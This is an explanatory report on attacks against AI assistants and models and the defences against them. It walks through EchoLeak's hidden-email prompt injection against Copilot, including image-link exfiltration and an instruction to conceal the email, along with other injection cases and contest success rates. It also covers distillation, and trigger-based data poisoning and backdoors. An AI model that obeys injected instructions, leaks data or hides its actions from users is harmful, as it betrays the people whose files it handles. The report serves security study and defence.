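Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, answers questions using the user's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending the user one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, using the researchers' account. The flaw put at risk anything Copilot could retrieve for the victim, including internal files and messages.

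The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions then made the model include an image in its answer and write confidential details into the image's web address. When the employee's program automatically tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server.

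Several design choices made this possible, the most basic being that Copilot combined outsiders' mail and internal documents in one prompt. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email evaded it because it was worded like a request to a human colleague. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing a link. The program also loaded images without asking the user. It accepted them only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address on request. The email also told the model not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

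Reports call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to click on anything the attacker sent, but the attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

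Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These changes block routes into and out of the model, but the model can still confuse data with instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that researchers again got Copilot to leak a password through a hidden input in August 2026.

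Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but this is true only if a controlled demonstration counts. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and repaired that July, in which an injected email collected sensitive information from the inbox and placed it in a link that the victim had to click. EchoLeak was new because it required no click.

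### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates range from zero to 92 per cent. The highest comes from Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products and tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that the attacks gradually steered the models towards forbidden content and unsafe actions over long conversations. These tests measured jailbreaks, and the attacker could read each reply before writing the next message, which the author of a malicious email usually cannot do. Cisco's figure is also a maximum, so the average for the eight models may have been much lower.

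The agent contest is closer to what firms face. Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security testing, ran it in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct ones. The gap was wider for forbidden actions than for forbidden text or leaks, with success rates of 36.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 4.2 per cent for direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's results for a much newer model.

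The contest's success rate depends on the denominator. The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, calculated per user session. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives only 3.4 per cent, since a session could presumably contain many attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest limited to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the co-authors work for developers whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

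Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But in nearly all scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to succeed, which lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in 23.7 per cent of the cases where it carried it out, and its overall rate was 0.5 per cent, so it must have carried out the action in about 2 per cent of attempts (0.5 ÷ 0.237). A firm that lost data would care about the 2 per cent, whether or not the attack was hidden.

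Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, using very strong attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred, but the actual figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The attempts were therefore not independent, probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds after a few attempts.

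Results also vary by setting. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

Newer models do much better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model with Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

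| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

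The browser safeguards combine a detector that inspects incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. They reduced the older model's rate from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent, a larger effect than changing the model had. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* leads with the result with safeguards, which was no failures in 129 scenarios. Without them, the model failed in 11 scenarios. Even the result with safeguards would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of real conditions.

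The coding result has a different weakness, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks developed on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might therefore succeed more than 0.56 per cent of the time.

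Anthropic also ran a Gray Swan benchmark on competitors' models. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but its models also ranked among the most resistant in the earlier contest, in which Gray Swan hid the models' names from contestants. PromptArmor, a security vendor that benefits if firms believe the problem persists, claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its own benchmark of office tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider.

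### Whether the flaw can be fixed

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. OpenAI, according to The Decoder, also conceded in December 2025 that a full solution may never come. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence, with no enforced boundary between them.
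2. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so no filter can list them all.
3. Training, markers and detectors therefore make injection less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.
4. Attackers can try repeatedly and adapt to whatever defence they meet.

If all four hold, some attacks will get through any defence that relies on the model to recognise them.

The first premise is true of current models, which is all that David C claims. A future architecture might give each token a tamper-proof label showing its source. That would help, but it would not settle which text the model should obey. If Dana tells her assistant to do whatever Kestrel's email asks, the email legitimately contains instructions. The assistant would have to judge which of those instructions Dana would accept, and an attacker could try to mislead it.

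Attacks reported in August 2026 support the second premise. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, hid instructions for xAI's assistant Grok on a web page by encrypting them. According to SC Media, safety filters usually scan text as it stands, so they missed the instructions, which became readable only when the model decrypted them. Grok then sent the user's personal data to an outside address. The researchers had told xAI about the flaw in June, but the attack still worked when the press reported it in August. The same method also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, so it can be used for jailbreaks too.

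The third premise still allows for a great deal of progress. David C himself recommends marking external text as data, which Microsoft found makes injection harder, and a better model alone cut the attack success rate in Anthropic's coding tests from 7.03 to 0.56 per cent. But even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each hostile email independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has an 18 per cent chance that at least one works. A firm might accept that risk for an assistant that summarises the news, but not for one that can make payments.

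On the fourth premise, Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. In their own contest, successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate. But real attackers have a harder task than contestants, because they often cannot see whether an attempt has worked and each failure may alert the victim. David C advises firms to log failed tool calls, since an attacker refining an attack is likely to cause some.

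The argument therefore shows that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, but not that attacks must remain common. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where even a rare successful attack would be intolerable.

### Limiting what an injected model can do

The main reply to this argument is to accept that someone will eventually deceive the model, and to limit what the deception can achieve. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with broad rights that can be tricked into acting for someone with fewer rights. He recommends putting safeguards in ordinary software, which enforces a rule regardless of what the model has read. The damage a deceived model can do then depends mainly on its permissions.

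A simple version of this idea came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under their rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. EchoLeak would have failed, because Copilot would have lost access to internal files as soon as it read an outsider's email. But Dana could no longer ask whether an email from Kestrel agrees with the contract, because answering requires both the email and an internal file.

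CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes how it works. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send the Kestrel contract to the colleague who requested it in this morning's mail. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

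1. A planning model sees only Dana's request. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the colleague's address, fetch the contract and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the address, it passes the email to a second, quarantined model, which returns the address but cannot give orders to the planning model.
3. The interpreter stores the address and the contract with labels that record where each came from and who may read it.
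4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

If a stranger's email tells the assistant to delete the delivery records, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes them. A different email might get the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of the colleague's. Separating the two models would not prevent this, since the program would still perform the right steps with the wrong address. The labels do prevent it, because if the contract is labeled as readable only by Marlow's staff, the policy blocks sending it to an outside address.

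The design makes an assistant less useful in some ways. The planning model never receives the mail, so it cannot plan steps that depend on what the mail says, which makes it difficult to handle a request to deal with whatever Kestrel has asked for. Someone at Marlow must also write the policies, and a strict policy blocks a legitimate message to Kestrel's new lawyer, while a loose one may allow a message to a stranger. If the system instead asks Dana to approve every doubtful action, it saves her less time, and she may start approving actions without checking them.

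CaMeL's guarantees also have limits. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the planning program uses a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. The labels also control actions but don't check whether the text is true, so an injected email can still cause the quarantined model to return a false summary, which Dana may believe.

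Other defences offer less control or are easier to add. A sandbox confines a program to approved functions, but if it permits email, it cannot distinguish Dana's emails from an attacker's. Microsoft combines several methods, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It marks untrusted text, runs a detector for injected instructions, and has developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, controls where information may flow. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer vendors who explain how their product reduces the risk.

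### Demonstrations and attacks on firms

Researchers developed EchoLeak and the Grok attack, as they did many of the best-documented cases. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search the user's Gmail inbox and send out what it found. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The disclosure did not identify any victims. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* described a similar flaw in Amazon's coding agent. A user could leak sensitive data just by opening a project that contained an attacker's text and sending the agent a message.

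Such demonstrations prove that a product had a weakness, often in the form customers used. They do not show how many attackers found it or tried to exploit it. Reddy and Gujral wrote in 2025 that there had been no confirmed breaches through prompt injection before EchoLeak, and EchoLeak itself had no known victims.

Some evidence suggests that criminals have since taken an interest. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and effort, but it does not show that any firm has been attacked. Help Net Security also mentions a "documented case" in which hidden instructions, posted as an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, hijacked an agent, which then extracted data from private repositories. It does not name a victim, so the case could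 be another demonstration.

Hackers have reportedly used jailbreaks in real attacks. Help Net Security describes a group linked to China that jailbroke an AI coding assistant and had it scan for open ports, identify vulnerabilities and write exploits, automating 80 to 90 per cent of the attack chain. The group used AI to carry out the attack, so the case is not evidence that anyone hijacked a firm's own assistant.

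A lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody has exploited a flaw. Users tend to see only an agent's final answer, so Dziemian and colleagues required attacks in their contest to be hidden from the user, and thousands met that requirement. Most products log the agent's actions, but the logs are often too long for people to check. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded the theft. A firm that suspected one would have needed OpenAI's records to confirm it.

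## Attacks on what a model has learned

Prompt injection works through text that a model reads while in use, but other attacks concern what the model learned beforehand. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. A firm can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of the firm's own examples. Marlow might fine-tune a model on ten years of letters to customers so that the model's drafts read like those letters.

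Five attacks target what a model has learned, and each gives the attacker something different:

- In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and finds out whether it was in the training data.
- In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to print passages of its training data word for word.
- In model inversion, the attacker works out sensitive details in the training data, such as a face or a customer's debts.
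- In model extraction, the attacker gains a working copy of the model's abilities, with or without any of its data.
- In data poisoning, the attacker gains influence over the model's behaviour. The attacker may tie that behaviour to a trigger, a word or phrase that ordinary users would hardly ever type. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

Data poisoning is different from planting a malicious model file, which attacks the computer that opens it regardless of what the model has learned.

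### Membership inference

Membership in the data set matters when it reveals something by itself. Suppose Marlow fine-tunes a model on its disciplinary files to help managers write warnings, and a colleague of Dana's has a copy of a letter complaining about her. If he can establish that the model was trained on that letter, he knows that the letter went into the disciplinary files.

The attack works because models usually predict text from their training data better than other text. The attacker measures the model's loss on the letter, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. A low loss alone is weak evidence, because a model can also predict a standard payment reminder that it has never seen. Better attacks therefore correct for how predictable the text is. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*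 (2026) compares several such methods. One measures the model's loss relative to its loss on the same text in lower case, and another relative to how much the compression program ZLIB can shrink the text.

One of the strongest attacks, LiRA, needs much more work. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and measures the record's loss in each. The attacker then works out which group the target model's loss fits better:

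Λ = *p*(loss | record in the training data) ÷ *p*(loss | record not in the training data)

A high ratio suggests that the record was a member. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that earlier researchers used weaker attacks or small models because training reference models takes so much compute. The weaker attacks were brittle, and their success was close to arbitrary. Hayes and colleagues scaled LiRA up to models of 1 billion parameters and trained their reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. Commercial assistants run on much larger models, so attacking one this way would take far more compute. Many chat products also show only the answer, without the probabilities needed to calculate a loss.

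Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true positive rate is the share of actual members that the attack identifies. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 5 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the attacker tries it on 100,000 records, of which 1 in 100 is a member. It finds 50 of the 1,000 members. It also accuses 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only 50 of its 149 accusations, or about a third, are correct. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are members, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of correct accusations is

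π*T* ÷ (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

If half of the candidates were members, a positive result from the same attack would be right 98 per cent of the time. Dana's colleague, who has reason to suspect that the letter is on file, could therefore trust a positive result more than a stranger testing letters at random could. Either of them would learn very little from a negative result, because the attack misses 95 per cent of members.

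These studies are researchers' experiments and do not document an attack on an ordinary firm. Such an attack would be hard to confirm, because the firm would see only some queries in its logs and the attacker would analyze the results on another computer.

### Training-data extraction and model inversion

A model that has memorised a letter may reproduce it when given the opening words. An attacker who knows how Marlow's letters begin can type "Further to your claim of" and have the model continue the text thousands of times. Most of the results will be invented, but the attacker can use a membership test to pick out those that the model predicts unusually well.

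Extraction depends on memorisation because small uncertainties multiply. If a model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of reproducing the whole passage in one attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it gives each a probability of 50 per cent, which is still a good prediction, the chance is about 8 in 10³¹. A long word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence that the model memorised the text. Models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. In a firm's correspondence these are often harmless templates, but they can also include an account number that appears at the foot of every letter to one customer.

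Model inversion can uncover data that the model never prints. The attacker searches for the input that best explains what the model put out:

*x̂* = the *x* that maximises *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*x*)

Here *y* is the output the attacker has seen and *x* is a candidate input. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that output given the candidate, and *P*(*x*) is how plausible the candidate is before the output is considered.

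Suppose Marlow trains a model to score how likely customers are to default. An attacker knows one customer's score, 0.57, and its size and industry, but not how many invoices it has left unpaid. The attacker enters the known facts with zero, one, two and three unpaid invoices, and the model returns 0.12, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.80. The customer probably has two unpaid invoices, because 0.58 is closest to 0.57, unless that number of unpaid invoices is very unusual for such firms. For a face recognition model, the attacker would instead start with a random image and repeatedly change it to raise the model's confidence that it shows Dana.

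However, the same search would work for a customer that was never in the training data, because the model has learned a general pattern, that unpaid invoices predict default, and the attacker has applied it to a known score. The attacker still learns the customer's secret, but removing the customer's record from the training data would not have prevented this. Strictly speaking, the attack recovers training data only if the model fits the customer's record more closely than the general pattern would.

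IBM's breach study is the nearest thing to a record of extraction or inversion at ordinary firms, and IBM defines inversion broadly enough to include word-for-word extraction. Some respondents evidently reported inversion, since IBM gives an average loss of $6.07 million for it, but IBM names no victim and describes no incident. Respondents may also have applied the term to other kinds of incident. A firm that finds a customer's details in a chatbot's answer cannot easily tell whether the model memorised them, the application retrieved them or the user typed them in earlier. To confirm extraction or inversion, an investigator would have to show that the details were in the training data and that the model could not have got them any other way.

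### Copying a model through queries

An attacker can copy a very simple model exactly. If Marlow's web shop calculates delivery charges as a fixed fee plus a rate per kilogram and a rate per kilometre, three well-chosen quotes give the attacker enough equations to solve for all three numbers. A large language model has billions of parameters, so attackers copy its behaviour instead. They send it many prompts, collect the answers and train another model to give similar ones.

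This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Originally, the smaller "student" model learned from the larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible output. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term now also covers training the student on the teacher's written answers and using the teacher to grade the student's answers.

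Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Google's Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers tried to obtain the full reasoning by telling the model which language to think in. Google believes they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

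Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying its Claude models on a much larger scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

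Both companies were describing attacks on themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The US government has since backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. At least one of its dates looks wrong, because it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

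The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes, and points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models even though Anthropic counted relatively few exchanges from it. But that count covers only queries to Anthropic's own models, and the advisory alleges that DeepSeek also drew on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the count may understate how much DeepSeek relied on distillation.

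In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company described this as early evidence. It can only measure the harvesting it detects, and its figure would not include data from distillers who buy other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of such conversations, which came from legitimate accounts.

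### Whether copying is a breach

Collecting a model's ordinary answers, even millions of them, is not a security breach, because customers are entitled to the answers they pay for. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls model extraction a form of intellectual property theft, but says it does not typically threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services.

Copying is usually a breach of contract, because Google's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid it. However, *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) notes that these terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a company that buys harvested answers from a data broker may not break any contract. The developer also has to prove who sent the queries and what harm they did, which Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* describes as difficult when a copier spreads the queries over many accounts and proxies.

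Evading a ban is more serious. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but Tiwari thinks it does not cover a distiller with a valid key and a paid subscription. Sokhansanj agrees that breaking the terms of service is generally not enough, but argues that someone who returns under a false identity after the developer has cut them off might violate the act. The two positions are compatible because Tiwari is considering an honest account. Anthropic alleges thousands of fraudulent ones. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also treats the legal stakes as depending on how the copier gained access.

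Trade secret law is less promising for developers. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website could be an improper way to acquire a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tiwari thinks developers might be able to use this ruling against distillers. But she concedes that the website's owner had never permitted collection on that scale, whereas an AI developer's paying customers have express permission to send queries. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim against distillers would very probably fail.

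Hidden reasoning is a harder case. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the legal position would change if distillers could obtain the full reasoning that developers keep private, but that there was no evidence of this. In October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (Reuters, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*), which implies that they had been getting some. If those tokens were Claude's protected reasoning, distillers obtained data they were not entitled to, which was a security breach as well as a breach of contract. If Claude had only written out a plausible account of its reasoning on request, the output was closer to an ordinary answer.

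All of the named victims are AI developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says a competitor could copy a firm's custom model for financial analysis, but does not report that anyone has. An ordinary firm might be in a weaker legal position than Google. If a competitor copied the chatbot in Marlow's web shop, Marlow could sue for breach of contract only if visitors had to accept terms that prohibited copying.

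### Data poisoning with hidden triggers

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more data, as developers do.

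Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

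For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages is therefore more likely to succeed than the older assumption implied, if the developer collects those pages and does not filter them out.

Gibberish is a nuisance that a firm would soon notice. The only other behaviour the researchers tested at this stage of training was a switch from English to German. Neither result shows that 250 web pages could teach a model to leak contracts or approve false invoices. The researchers suggest that future work test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this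 as inconclusive. In their German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

The group did test a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. It trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples in which the model complied when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results when the group fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

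This result is more relevant to firms, but the researchers had complete control over the poisoned examples, including the answers. If Marlow fine-tunes a model on customers' questions and its own staff's replies, a hostile customer can write only the questions. Teaching the model to comply with a trigger would probably require someone who can also write or edit the replies, such as an employee or contractor. Souly and colleagues mention that contractors could be infiltrated, but note that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web pages. They say they have not demonstrated any attack from start to finish, and the study does not document a case at a firm.

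It also leaves open whether fine-tuning on clean letters would weaken the backdoor if Marlow bought a poisoned model. Marlow could not find out by ordinary testing, because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

A firm that wants a model to use its records can fine-tune the model on them or have the application retrieve them from a document store, as Marlow's assistant does. The choice changes what an attacker can reach with each attack.

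| Attack | If Marlow fine-tunes on its records | If Marlow retrieves them at query time |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Anyone who can query the model can test a record, with uncertain results | A user can ask about a record directly if the search covers it |
| Training-data extraction | Any user may be able to bring up memorised passages | The model has memorised nothing from the store, but the application can supply whole passages |
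| Model inversion | A user may be able to infer details from the outputs | The model has learned nothing from the records |
| Model extraction | The copy may include what the model learned from the records | The copy includes only what appears in the collected answers |
| Data poisoning | Altered records affect the model until Marlow retrains or replaces it | Altered records affect answers that use them, until Marlow removes them |

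Fine-tuning mixes all the records into one set of parameters. If Marlow includes the board papers, it would have to run a separate model for each group to give directors the model's knowledge of them and withhold it from Dana. To remove one customer's letters, it would normally have to discard the fine-tuned model and train a new one without them.

With retrieval, Marlow can check each user's rights before the search and can delete documents. But when those controls fail, the attacker gets more, because the application gives the model the exact text of the contract, and the model does not need to have memorised it. EchoLeak exposed Copilot users' files this way. An attacker can also plant a document that contains a prompt injection, which needs no training run.

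Retrieval is still the better choice for records that only some people may read, as long as the search uses the user's own access rights. A firm can correct an access rule within minutes, but it may never find out exactly what a fine-tuned model has memorised. Fine-tuning suits material that every user of the model may see. Marlow could teach the model its style by fine-tuning on letters with the names, prices and account numbers removed, and leave the contracts in the document store.

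## Flaws in the software and servers that run models

The supplier of Marlow's assistant runs the model on its own servers and has to keep them secure. Marlow would take over that work if it downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a rented server, perhaps to keep control of its contracts. It would then depend on several layers of software and equipment, each with its own typical flaw.

| Layer | What it does | Typical flaw |
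|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stores the model's parameters and sometimes code | The file contains commands that run when someone opens it |
| Loading library | Turns the file into a working model in memory | The library runs code from the file or mishandles malformed data |
| Inference server | Receives prompts, runs the model and returns its output | The server trusts messages from anyone who can reach it |
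| Orchestration framework | Connects the model to documents, tools and other models | The framework runs code that a stranger or the model supplied |
| Cloud host | Provides the computer, storage and network | A wrong setting opens the server or its storage to the internet |

To exploit most of these flaws, an attacker does not have to deceive the model or alter what it has learned.

### Model files that run code when opened

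Programmers call saving a model to a file serialisation, and loading it again deserialisation. Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, whose built-in format for this is pickle. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file is a small program that tells Python how to rebuild the saved object, and some of its instructions can call other functions. An attack using such a file might go as follows:

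1. The attacker takes a working model and adds an instruction to its pickle file. An honest file might call a function that reads the model's parameters. The attacker's instruction calls `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system.
2. The attacker uploads the file to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face under a plausible name.
3. A Marlow programmer downloads the file and loads it.
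4. Python follows the instructions in order. When it reaches the attacker's, it runs the command with all the rights of the programmer's account.
5. Python finishes rebuilding the model, which then works normally, so the programmer has no reason to be suspicious.

The command runs before anyone has typed a prompt, so the model's safety training cannot prevent it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which the command is meant to delete everything on the machine. Real attacks have often been less conspicuous. Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or let the attacker control the computer remotely.

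In March 2025, about 45 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues identified these files by extension, so the figure includes both harmless and malicious files.

Scanners search pickle files for functions known to be dangerous. An attacker can evade them by using a function that is not on the scanner's list or by calling a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues got malicious models past two leading scanners in these ways. A restricted loader allows only approved functions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has used one by default since version 2.6. But of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4 per cent) contained a model that this loader would not load. Some other libraries turn off the restriction so that their own models will load.

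PickleBall, a tool the researchers built, analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its harmless models need, and blocks all others. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test, some of which were synthetic, but it also failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. A programmer who needs a blocked harmless model may be tempted to turn the protection off.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

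Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores the model's parameters and the labels needed to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so opening a safetensors file cannot run an attacker's command the way opening a pickle file can. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

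In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found six published flaws in which programs mishandled memory while reading model files. They warn that such flaws occur even with supposedly safe formats. In one case, a damaged file in GGUF, a format for language models, could crash the program that opened it.

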